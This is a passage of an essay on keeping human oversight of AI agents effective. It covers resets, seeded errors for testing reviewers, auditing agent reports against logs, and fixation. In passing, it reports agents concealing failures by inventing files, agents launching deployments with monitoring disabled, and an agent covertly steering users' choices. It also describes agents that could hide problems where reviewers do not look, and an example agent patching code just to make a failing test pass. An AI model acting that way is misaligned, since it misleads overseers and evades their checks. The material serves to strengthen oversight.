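How the students felt also affected how well they took over. Every three minutes, they rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. When their fatigue was one point above average, they were 1.4 times less likely to do so. Students tended to perform better when their trust was higher than usual, the opposite of what would happen if trust simply made people complacent. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better sense of when they could rely on the system.

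An earlier experiment by the same group found that increased trust went with slower takeovers and that workload made no difference. The new study didn't reproduce these results, even though one of its two systems was identical to the earlier one. It would therefore be premature to build a system that uses people's ratings of themselves to decide when to return control.

The workload and fatigue results reveal a problem with performance triggers. A person's monitoring can get worse from boredom or exhaustion, and a trigger based only on missed failures doesn't distinguish between the two. Giving the engine task back might wake up a bored operator, but it would add to the load of an exhausted one, who is less able to handle it.

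In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) tested an extreme version of this in a driving simulator. Thirty-one people drove at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD at six points. An eye tracker detected when they had looked away from the road for 1.5 seconds. In one condition, the car then took over the steering. In another, the car had been steering and then handed control to the distracted driver.

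Drivers' largest deviation from the centre of the lane was greater when the system forced them to steer than when it steered for them. They also preferred the automatic backup. Neither result is surprising, since the simulated autopilot kept the car in the middle of the lane and never failed. But the forced condition resembles what real cars do, as Cabrall and colleagues found that many 2017 models with automated steering returned control to drivers when they became inattentive.

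The manufacturers' approach might still make sense as a deterrent, because a driver who expects to lose the automation has a reason to keep watching the road. The experiment couldn't detect this, because participants were instructed to look away. Even so, shutting off the automation while the driver is still looking at the CD player is a bad idea. A warning followed by a controlled slowdown would give the driver the same incentive with less danger.

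*Under pressure*, a study of drivers whose simulated automated car suffered a ransomware attack or a screen failure, also found that steering was less steady after people took over. The comparison was with automated driving, so part of the difference may be that people steer less smoothly than machines. All but one of those who took over still controlled their speed safely.

People don't always perform measurably worse after taking a task back from automation. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) had 24 people work manually for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then manually for another ten. They did no worse in the second manual period than in the first. The change was probably easier because the timing was regular, nothing had gone wrong when the task came back, and ten minutes gave people little time to lose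 track of it.

Switching more often might cancel the benefit. In an experiment described in Morrison's collection, participants could hand the steering task to the computer for two minutes at a time, and did so between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Performance was worse with more switches, although the difference seemed smaller when people controlled the timing. The analysis was preliminary, and people may have switched more often because they were already struggling.

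Planned returns of control therefore look much safer than emergency ones. The end of a unit of work is a good time for them, as it is for approval prompts.

### What a machine reset keeps and loses

A language model is in one way much easier to reset than a person, because it normally keeps nothing from one request to the next. The program around it stores the conversation and resends the relevant parts with each new request as the model's context. If the program leaves out the phrase "rounding bug", the phrase no longer affects the model's answers.

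Clearing the machine's history is difficult because the same information is often stored in several places. With a coding agent, it may be in the conversation, in a file of notes that the agent loads at the start of each session, and in comments the agent wrote in the code. A checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, may cover the files, the conversation or both.

| Action | What it removes | What can survive |
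|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation | The earlier messages, tool results and plan | Edited files, saved notes, comments in the code |
| Delete a saved note | That note, in future sessions | The same claim in the current conversation or in a comment |
| Restore a checkpoint of the files | Edits made since the checkpoint | The conversation, which still describes the edits as a fix |
| Restore a checkpoint of files and conversation | Both of these | Saved notes, and effects elsewhere, such as e-mails or database changes |

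A partial reset can also happen without anyone asking for it. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context, many programs replace the earlier messages with a summary, which tends to keep conclusions and drop the evidence for them. The summary would keep "Fixed a rounding bug in checkout" but might leave out the order with two items at $1.06. The agent would then have the mistaken diagnosis without the figures that could show it was wrong.

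A full restart removes the errors, but it also removes correct information, such as a warning never to touch the live database or a list of approaches that have already failed. The developer has to supply this information again or keep it in a separate file. A file of constraints and observed facts is useful in a new session, but it should include explanations of the fault only if someone has confirmed them.

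### Do models do better after a restart?

The main evidence that a long conversation can harm a model's work comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks with complete instructions, such as writing a function or a database query, and split the instructions for each task into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

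In one of the paper's examples, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Someone who reads the whole problem at once can work out that eight melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12 an hour, so Jay needs five hours. When the problem is given in pieces, the melting comes last. A model that answers before then will answer three hours, and it has to revise that answer when the final piece arrives.

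Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. The average score was 90 per cent when the models received the whole instruction at once and 65 per cent when the information came in pieces. Scores fell even in conversations of two turns. The large number of conversations let the researchers separate two causes of the drop. The models' best attempts became only slightly worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task grew much more.

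They trace this to models writing long replies, proposing complete solutions too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relying too heavily on their own earlier attempts. The agent at the shop similarly assumed that the rounding function was wrong before anyone had mentioned the tax rules.

These results support restarting fairly directly. A developer who has learned what the task requires can open a new session and put all the requirements in the first message, which recreates the condition where the models averaged 90 per cent. Laban and colleagues also tested repeating the information inside the old conversation, either by restating everything in a final message or by repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn. Both methods recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that the models' earlier wrong answers continued to interfere.

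The argument has limits. A developer can write a complete first message only after learning what to put in it, and people often learn that through the conversation. The test also used correct instructions. If the developer's diagnosis is wrong, stating it clearly in one message would remove the confusion but keep the error. And since the models' attempts varied so much, a second run may succeed partly by luck, so the developer still needs a way to tell which result is right.

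*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation and attributes the problem mainly to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean. It also points out that Laban and colleagues' simulated users were passive and never corrected a model's wrong assumptions, though many real users would. A range of models recovered much of the lost performance when an added step rewrote the user's input to clarify their intent.

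The practical advice is similar whichever explanation is right, because a restart and a rewrite both give the model a clear statement of the task. An automatic rewrite has to infer the user's intention from the conversation, and at the shop it would probably conclude that the developer wanted a rounding fix. If the developer restarts and writes the new message, they have at least a chance to notice that the tax rule is missing.

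The models that Laban and colleagues tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may lose less performance. But conversation history still strongly affected most of the models in Yang's 2026 study. Neither study tested long sessions in which an agent edits real code and a developer restarts it partway through. Such a test would be the most useful one for deciding when to restart a coding agent.

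### Resetting both sides

For a combined reset at the shop, the developer would first stop the agent, restore the files and orders, and delete any saved note about rounding. Before opening a new session, they would write a message containing only what they had observed: the prices and tax rate in the failing order, the tax the test expects, and the tax the code returns. The message would contain no diagnosis, so the agent would have to look for one.

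It may still settle on rounding, because it is the same model, with the same tendency to make a failing test pass. If it reaches the same diagnosis again, that is weak support at most. In the small model of shared bias, too, a single reset left the long-run error unchanged.

The developer's assumptions are harder to clear. Writing down observations separately from explanations is a start, but someone who believes in a rounding bug may choose observations that point to one. A colleague who has never seen the exchange doesn't have this problem, but needs time to learn how the checkout code works and may approve the first plausible answer without that time. Bringing in a colleague seems worthwhile for a change that affects every customer's bill, but not for a spelling mistake on the invoice page.

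### Reminders to take a break

Some laws and products are now designed to interrupt long chatbot conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which offer social conversation and can sustain a relationship with the user. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default display a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The reminder tells the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

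China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (*South China Morning Post*, July 2026). Regulators' December 2025 draft called for a pop-up or similar reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as minors. OpenAI voluntarily introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025. During long sessions, users see a message suggesting a break and can choose to keep chatting.

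A reminder is a very light form of reset. If the user clicks to continue, neither the user nor the conversation has changed. If the user leaves, they may rest, talk to somebody else or forget some of what the chatbot said. But the conversation keeps its history, so a user who returns the next day gets the same agreeable replies.

The intervals also look long compared with how fast beliefs can shift. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, people became more confident in wrong answers during sessions of about five minutes. A teenager could exchange hundreds of messages before the first reminder that California requires. With a shorter interval, more conversations would include a reminder, but the reminders could cause the same fatigue as approval prompts.

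Evidence that these reminders work is scarce. OpenAI announced its feature without publishing figures on how many people took a break. The California law requires operators to show the message, which is easy to verify, but sets no standard for whether anyone acts on it. The experiments on fatigue and monitoring give some reason to expect that rest helps, but their participants were watching for aircraft conflicts and engine faults, and a lonely person talking to a companion chatbot has different reasons for staying.

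A company could test its break reminders by showing them to a random half of its users. It would need to record whether people left, how long they stayed away and whether they returned to the same conversation. To assess the risk of belief amplification, it would also have to ask what they believed before and after, because a person can take every suggested break and come back just as convinced. A second test could offer some returning users a new conversation without the old history and compare them with users who resume the old one.

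## Checking whether the oversight itself still works

Approval prompts, stop buttons and resets need testing as much as break reminders do. A break point that worked when a company installed it can later fail without any visible change, because the prompt still appears and the person still clicks.

Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to know whether the developer's review of the agent's work is any good. If she reads the rounding edit herself, she is inspecting an output and might find one wrong edit. To inspect the loop, she would ask what the developer saw before approving the edit, how long they looked, and how often they would catch a similar mistake. She can't learn this from a week of correct outputs, since the agent may have made no mistakes that week.

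### Why the approval rate says little

The share of actions a reviewer approves is the easiest number to collect. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. One reviewer rejects those 10, and another rejects 10 safe actions instead. Both approve 99% of the actions, but the second approves all 10 harmful ones.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
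| Harmful actions caught | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safe actions rejected | 0 of 990 | 10 of 990 |

The rejection rate is more informative if someone has measured how often the agent goes wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. This holds only over enough actions, because an agent that errs on average once in 100 actions has a 60 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 50. Over thousands of actions, if 1 per cent are harmful and a reviewer rejects only 0.2 per cent, the reviewer can't be catching more than a fifth of the harmful ones. A rejection rate of 1 per cent wouldn't show that the reviewer is catching them all, because a careless reviewer can have the same rate.

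### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault placed in the work on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches it. Mitchell and colleagues, who call such faults canaries, propose planting them in agents' output. At the shop, this could work as follows:

1. The owner names the kind of error that matters, such as a change that overcharges customers.
2. A second programmer takes changes that someone has already verified and plants the error in a few of them.
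3. The system mixes these into the developer's normal queue at unpredictable times. It never applies a seeded change, whatever the developer decides.
4. The owner counts the seeded errors that the developer misses and the sound changes that the developer rejects.
5. The developer learns the result soon afterwards.

The owner knows how many errors she planted, so she can calculate the share the developer caught, which she can't get from the approval rate. But the estimate is imprecise when the test is small. If the developer catches 3 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 38 per cent. That is enough to show that the developer misses most errors of this kind, but 20 errors are too few to track a decline, because even a fall from 8 in 20 to 3 in 20 could be due to chance.

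With 200 seeded errors and the same 15 per cent caught, the interval would narrow to about 10 to 21 per cent. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, with one in 100 seeded, would need 400 working days to see that many. Smaller organisations would therefore have to pool results from several reviewers, which hides individual differences, or run separate test sessions, in which people know they are being tested.

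The owner also has to weigh the errors caught against the sound changes rejected. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine both counts in a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. Someone who catches 50 per cent of errors and rejects 5 per cent of sound cases has a d′ of 1.645, as does someone who catches 79 per cent and rejects 20 per cent. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the second person is stricter but no better at telling errors from sound cases.

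Seeded errors only measure how well people catch the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If everyone at the shop believes in the rounding bug, nobody will plant an error that tests that belief. Seeding also makes errors more common. Adding 20 planted errors to the 1,000 actions in the example would raise the share of bad actions from 1 to almost 3 per cent, and rare targets are harder to detect than common ones. The test may therefore overstate how well the developer does when no errors are planted, though it may also keep the developer more alert while it runs.

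### Threat images at airports

Airport security staff have worked with seeded errors for at least 20 years. A threat image projection system stores X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs, and inserts one into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the threat, then gives the screener feedback. Many countries require it, partly because screeners almost never see a real bomb and would otherwise have little idea how well they were doing.

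Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) examined the method in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* at a European airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of the projected threats. Fifty-one screeners then rated 600 of the images. By their ratings, 34 per cent of projected images looked unrealistic, either because the software had placed the object badly or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. The figure was 65 per cent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for images of bags.

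Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88 per cent probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. The ratings suggest that even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught at least roughly 82 per cent of the others. Real bombs may be harder to find than realistic pictures of them. The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

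Screeners do far better than the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study, who refused about 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Looking for threats is a screener's whole task, and screeners get training and regular feedback, while Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a programming task. The airport result shows that people can score well on seeded errors when finding them is their job, but not how much of that success comes from the seeding.

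### Tests on people who supervise AI

Seeded errors are now common in tests of automated reviewers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated reviewers in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They know of no comparable published test of the AI company employees who check what such reviewers flag. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

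Anthropic's planted-command study and the experiments with flawed suggestions or unrequested actions tested people, but none of them shows whether regularly planting such tests keeps people who supervise AI alert over months of work.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws, such as code changes that hide a way in for attackers, across all their agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. They also propose planting flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for humans, such as whether to release a model, and counting how many the humans override. This second test seems worth running, because in a trial they cite, 86 per cent of people's choices matched the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

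A company would need to score the monitors and the people separately as well as together. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and staff read about 50 of them after automated filtering. If the filter chose at random, a flagged flaw would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The combined score might therefore be poor because of the filter, even if the reviewers were excellent. To measure the reviewers, the company has to put some seeded flaws directly into the records they read.

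### Changes in how people review

Review times and override rates cost less to collect than seeded errors, because most approval tools can record them automatically. The first step is to establish a baseline while other evidence shows that the reviewer is catching mistakes, with separate figures for small and large changes. The next step is to look for departures from it. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for these:

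- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Review time doesn't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time.
- The reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Each pattern can have an innocent explanation. A developer who took 40 seconds per change in March and 15 in June may have stopped reading, or may have learned the code. Developers also disagree with the agent less often when it improves. Only extreme values are conclusive, since nobody can read 400 changed lines in eight seconds. A long review time is weak evidence of care, because the developer may have left the prompt open while doing something else.

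Mitchell and colleagues propose these signs without testing them. The signs are probably most useful for deciding when to run a stronger check. If review times halve, the owner could plant more errors that month and see whether the developer still catches them.

### Comparing an agent's report with its log

A reviewer who reads attentively can still approve bad work if the agent's summary is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files or substituting sources they couldn't find. They recommend checking summaries against the raw record of what the agent did:

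1. The program around the agent records every command and its result in a place the agent can't alter. This matters because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.
2. An auditor picks finished tasks at random and adds some with high stakes.
3. The auditor looks for a log entry that supports each claim in the agent's summary.
4. The auditor then reads the log for important actions that the summary leaves out.

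The last step is easy to skip because an omission leaves nothing in the summary to check. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by deleting information. A company that uses AI to audit agents' summaries should therefore test it on omissions as well as false claims.

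An automated auditor also needs to check enough entries. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs that might contain one planted wrong figure. The reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors when it could look up only one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it had nine look-ups.

If an auditor checks 60 summaries and all of them match their logs, as many as 5 per cent of the agent's summaries could still be misleading. This check also can't reveal a wrong diagnosis. At the shop, the summary would match the log, which would show that the agent edited the rounding function and that every test passed.

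### Cases decided without the machine

The owner can also have the developer review a random sample of changes without the agent's explanation or any automated check. Someone else then determines the correct answer for each change, and the owner compares the developer's results with those from assisted reviews. If withholding the machine's help could harm someone, as it might in a hospital, the sample can come from old cases with known outcomes.

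The comparison is most informative if the owner also scores the machine alone. In an invented case based on Gan and Gan's model, a person working alone catches 50 per cent of errors and an automated checker alone catches 80 per cent, each while rejecting 5 per cent of sound cases. Their d′ values are 1.645 and 2.5. If the two draw on independent evidence and the person uses both fully, the squares of these values add up:

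1.645² + 2.5² = 2.99²

Together they should then catch 91 per cent of errors. If they catch only 80 per cent, the person is adding nothing to what the checker finds alone, either because both notice the same errors or because the person is deferring to the checker. This calculation applies when the checker gives a graded score; a simple pass or fail would lower the expected total somewhat.

An unaided sample can also reveal a loss of skill that good assisted results would hide. The strongest evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Gan and Gan cite a multicentre study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these before their centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This is closer to a before-and-after test of unaided work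 than anything available for people who supervise agents. But the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

### Debriefs

These checks can find a weakness without explaining it. In a debrief, or after-action review, people hold a structured discussion of a specific event to work out what happened and decide what to do differently. In *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises teams to recap the key events, ask what went well and what they could improve, and set goals without blaming individuals.

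In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples totaling 2,136 teams or individuals. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the average effect as a 25 per cent improvement. This appears to be a gain in percentile rank, meaning that the average debriefed performer would do better than 75 per cent of the comparison group instead of 50 per cent. It doesn't mean that people made a quarter fewer mistakes.

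Many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random, and 40 of the 46 samples came from simulations. None concerned people supervising AI agents. Debriefs with a facilitator seemed to work much better than those without (0.75 against 0.25), but only two samples had no facilitator. The overall result makes debriefing reasonable to try after a missed error, especially as it takes little time.

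Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a discussion as a debrief only if it draws on more than one source of information, such as a colleague, an observer or a recording. A developer who asks the agent why the rounding edit was wrong would be relying on the same account that misled them. By going through the raw log with a colleague, they could find the point where somebody should have asked about the tax rule.

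### Surveillance, recognisable seeds and gaming

Recording how long people take and what they miss is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could collect the data to improve oversight and later use them to decide whom to dismiss. Using the data this way would also damage the checks. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research showing that people who expect feedback to be used against them become defensive and share less information.

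An employer can reduce the problem by telling staff what it records, reporting most results for whole teams and keeping all results out of performance reviews. It can't eliminate the problem, because someone has to know which reviewer needs help. Individual testing is easy to justify for an airport screener, whose mistake could lead to deaths. For a developer at a shop, team results and an occasional test would probably be enough.

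Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Some airport screeners spot projected images because they look artificial, and a developer might notice that planted errors always arrive on Mondays. People may also take more care when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues accept that seeded tests plausibly overstate real detection for this reason. A low score is still informative, since a reviewer who misses errors that are easier to catch than real ones has a serious problem. A rising score is harder to trust, because the reviewer may only be getting better at spotting seeds. It would help to base new seeds on recent real mistakes and to ask reviewers afterwards whether they recognised them as seeds.

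Reviewers may also work towards whatever their employer measures. They could keep prompts open longer to look careful, reject trivial changes to raise their override rate, or search only for the kinds of error the employer plants. Employers can make this harder by using several measures, counting how often reviewers reject sound changes, and not tying pay to the scores.

The agent could adapt too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what a reviewer won't inspect could hide problems there. A list of missed seeds describes the reviewer's blind spots, so a company should keep it away from the agent and out of later models' training data.

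### What should follow a failed check

Test results can easily go unused. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some American airports failed to submit their threat-image results to the national database between 2009 and 2014 because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also didn't systematically analyse test results for national trends that could inform training. The TSA later acted on GAO's recommendation to collect the missing data.

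Some other settings have clearer consequences for falling short. At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter, and those who work fewer complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check automated work, including a minimum amount of unaided checking and a supervised return for anyone who does less.

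Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed canary should trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. The choice should depend on the likely cause, which a combination of checks can help identify.

| What the checks find | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer catches errors early in a session but not late | Fatigue | Shorter sessions or fewer prompts |
| The reviewer catches errors alone but not with the agent's explanation | Deference to the machine | The reviewer answers before seeing the explanation |
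| The reviewer misses errors either way | Missing knowledge or skill | Retraining, with a second reviewer in the meantime |
| Most reviewers miss the same error | A poor display | The evidence that the prompt shows |
| The agent's summaries leave out important actions | Unreliable reporting | Reviewers see the log entries themselves |

Skills may keep fading until retraining works. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a team that loses 10 per cent of its capability each month and has to wait four months for new training to take effect. To stay above the minimum in the meantime, the team must start 37 per cent above it (1/0.9³ = 1.37). Real rates of loss are unknown, but the score that triggers retraining should be higher than the lowest score the organisation can accept.

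Problems also have to be fixed quickly. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the run ended only two and a half hours after that. A seeded test that stops when the reviewer clicks "reject" would miss such a delay, so some tests should continue until someone has halted the agent.

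A failed check also casts doubt on earlier approvals. If the developer catches 15 per cent of harmful changes, about 85 per cent have gone through, and the interval of 3 to 38 per cent means the share missed could be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent. The owner should have someone else recheck the changes approved since the developer last passed a check, starting with those that affect what customers pay. Until the developer passes a new test, the agent could still prepare changes to live orders, but a second person would have to approve them before it applied them.

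## Changing how the problem is understood

Requiring a second person to approve changes to live orders won't help much if both people are working on the wrong problem. Suppose the developer at the shop notices that an order for one $1.01 item carries 11 cents of tax. The agent's first patch rounded every fraction of a cent up, so its second patch rounds up only when an order has more than one item. This fixes the $1.01 order, and the original test still passes. But an order for two $1.01 items is taxed 21 cents, although both ways of calculating the tax give 20.

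No sensible rule for rounding the total will work, so asking for a third patch to that rule won't help the developer. The original test requires 21.2 cents to become 22, and the new order requires 20.2 cents to become 20.

A change of frame replaces the question being asked, or what counts as evidence, while a correction replaces only an answer. Both patches answered the question "How should the code round the total?" The frame changes when somebody asks whether the test is wrong. Passing the test then no longer shows that the code is right, and the evidence that matters is the tax authority's rule, which nobody has looked up.

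The code may still need to change after the problem is reframed. If the rule requires rounding on each item, the test was right and the code has to calculate tax differently. But the developer would know this from the rule instead of guessing at it through patches.

### Fixation and cognitive lockup

*Behind Human Error* reviews how people handle incidents in settings such as cockpits, operating rooms and control centres. It describes fixation as a failure to revise an assessment despite opportunities to do so. The first assessment usually fits the information available at the time. As the situation changes, people miss new evidence, discount it or explain it away. The operating teams at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl seem to have done this.

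De Keyser and Woods (1990), whose work the review summarises, found three patterns:

- "Everything but that": people consider many explanations but never the right one. The developer blames the rounding function, then the currency library, then the database.
- "This and nothing else": people repeat one approach although it isn't working. The developer asks for a fourth rounding patch.
- "Everything is O.K.": people don't react to signs of trouble. The developer dismisses the 11 cents as a display glitch.

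A team that is trying lots of ideas can therefore be as fixated as one that is trying the same idea repeatedly.

Fixation is easier to identify afterwards than at the time. Some contradictory signals are false alarms that people are right to ignore. Some problems also mislead careful people because strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer, such as a rounding error when a tax bill is one cent short, and only weaker, later cues suggest the right one.

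A related term is cognitive lockup, which SKYbrary's *Cognitive Lockup* (2024) defines, following Moray and Rotenberg, as the tendency of operators to deal with disturbances one after another. Pilots become reluctant to leave their current task, even for a more urgent one. SKYbrary gives the example of an Eastern Airlines crew preoccupied with a cockpit light.

*Behind Human Error* treats lockup and fixation as the same thing, but separating them is useful. The crew could have been right about the light and still have crashed, because they needed to attend to something else. A loud alarm that ranks problems by urgency might have helped them, but it would help less with someone who hears it and explains it away.

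### How frames and data shape each other

*FOCUS*, a report for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), gives a more detailed account of how people form and change frames. In its data-frame theory, at most three or four striking facts suggest a frame, which then determines which other facts people notice and how they interpret them. At the shop, the first facts were a failing test and a one-cent gap, which suggested a rounding bug.

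People can then add detail to the frame, question it, defend it, compare it with others, look for a new one or switch to another. They usually start questioning a frame when they notice an anomaly, a fact that doesn't fit it. But an anomaly can also lead them to defend the frame with what Sieck and colleagues call knowledge shields, arguments for dismissing the fact.

One of their cases comes from Afghanistan in 2002, where US forces learned that a provincial governor was meeting their adversaries. Most Americans there concluded that he was hostile. One officer thought the governor might not understand how the meetings looked, but moved towards the majority view after a report of a second meeting. The governor was actually trying to improve relations between local groups. The second meeting fitted all three explanations equally well, so it shouldn't have changed the officer's mind much.

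The theory implies that an anomaly leads people to abandon a frame only if someone tries to explain it. Sieck and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunbar (1993) in which people started with a wrong hypothesis and tried to discover how genes control other genes. Those who kept looking for evidence to support the hypothesis never found the mechanism, while those who tried to explain their unexpected results generally did.

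Sieck and colleagues then gave a similar problem to soldiers and civilians. In the scenario, US forces in Kosovo gradually withdraw the armoured escorts from a bus that takes Serb students to college. The number of daily riders falls from 60–80 to 10.

| Question the participant raised | Laypeople | Trained novices | People with field experience | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the students stop riding? | 10% | 4% | 23% | 50% |
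| Is someone else deciding for them? | 5% | 9% | 23% | 50% |

Overall, 73 per cent of participants recognised the drop as the main problem, but few asked what had caused it. The groups were small, so the individual percentages are unreliable, but the difference between participants with and without field experience was statistically significant. Only three participants suggested the real cause, that the students' mothers were keeping them off the bus. Participants with field experience were no more likely to guess this. A good question helps people see what they need to find out, but someone still has to ask the students to get the answer.

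### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The developer may also have doubts about the test and not voice them. This problem concerned Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) compares most learning in organisations to a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees. He calls this single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without questioning the goal. A thermostat capable of double-loop learning would also check whether 68 is the right setting.

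Argyris argues that organisations suppress the questioning of goals because it threatens people. It can embarrass whoever set the goal, so employees hide the problem and then hide that they are hiding it. At one large newspaper, the top managers competed with each other and insisted that a clearer structure and a better financial information system would fix this. A year later, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new system.

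The theories therefore imply different ways to help the shop. Research on fixation suggests bringing in someone who hasn't seen the earlier exchange. Data-frame theory suggests giving the developer the two orders that need opposite rounding and asking for an explanation of both. Argyris would expect neither to work if the owner wrote the test and nobody dares to tell her it might be wrong. According to a summary of Argyris's *Double loop learning in organizations* (1977), double-loop learning requires people to be free to confront assumptions and have opposing ideas to compare.

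Argyris's explanation is plausible but hard to test, since a successful cover-up leaves little evidence. He conceded in the 1982 article that nobody had yet done the research needed to recommend a remedy.

### Newcomers, time-outs and premortems

As in a combined reset, a newcomer gets the observations without the diagnosis and writes down what the problem might be before reading the history. *Behind Human Error* reports that someone with a fresh point of view is usually needed to break a fixation. This finding comes from studies of how people revised, or failed to revise, mistaken assessments, and it doesn't show how often newcomers accept the existing view. The review also mentions having some team members form their views separately from the start, so the team doesn't have to find a newcomer later.

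In a diagnostic time-out, the existing team does something similar. It stops at a set point, restates what it has observed, and lists at least one other explanation. It then asks which facts the current explanation doesn't account for, and chooses a check that would distinguish between the explanations. A useful question at the shop would be, "If this test didn't exist, would anyone think the code was wrong?"

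Repeated failure is a good trigger for a time-out. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent sure that the rounding function is at fault, and that if it is, each patch has a 60 per cent chance of working. If the fault lies elsewhere, no patch to the function will work. The chance that the fault lies elsewhere then rises from 10 per cent to 22 per cent after one failed patch, 41 per cent after two, and 63 per cent after three. Stopping after the third failure would therefore catch many wrong frames without interrupting every repair.

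The rule works only if people recognise the failures. The agent's first patch passed every test, so it looked like a success until the developer noticed the 11 cents.

A premortem takes place before the work begins. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has already failed, and everyone writes down reasons on their own. They take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the team changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. At the shop, the owner might say, "It's three months from now, and we've had to refund tax to hundreds of customers. What went wrong?" Someone might write, "We never checked which tax rule applies."

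A premortem eases some of the fear that Argyris describes, because the leader has asked for bad news and nobody has to volunteer it. But the team can draw its reasons for failure only from what it already knows or suspects, and a long list doesn't prove that the plan got better. To find that out, a company would have to run premortems on a random selection of its projects and compare how many serious problems those projects and the others met later.

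### Asking an AI for evidence instead of an answer

An AI system can also help people compare explanations if it gives evidence for and against each one and leaves the decision to them, instead of starting with a recommendation. Miller proposed this design in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. In the usual design, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend", the system gives an answer and then justifies it.

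*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that does this for images of skin. Users can see the positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. The tool uses a measure called weight of evidence, which is usually defined as

weight = log (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the developer is deciding whether the rounding function is faulty or the test assumes a different tax method. The checkout test, whose failure started the repair, would fail in either case, so the ratio is 1, the weight is zero, and the failure favors neither hypothesis.

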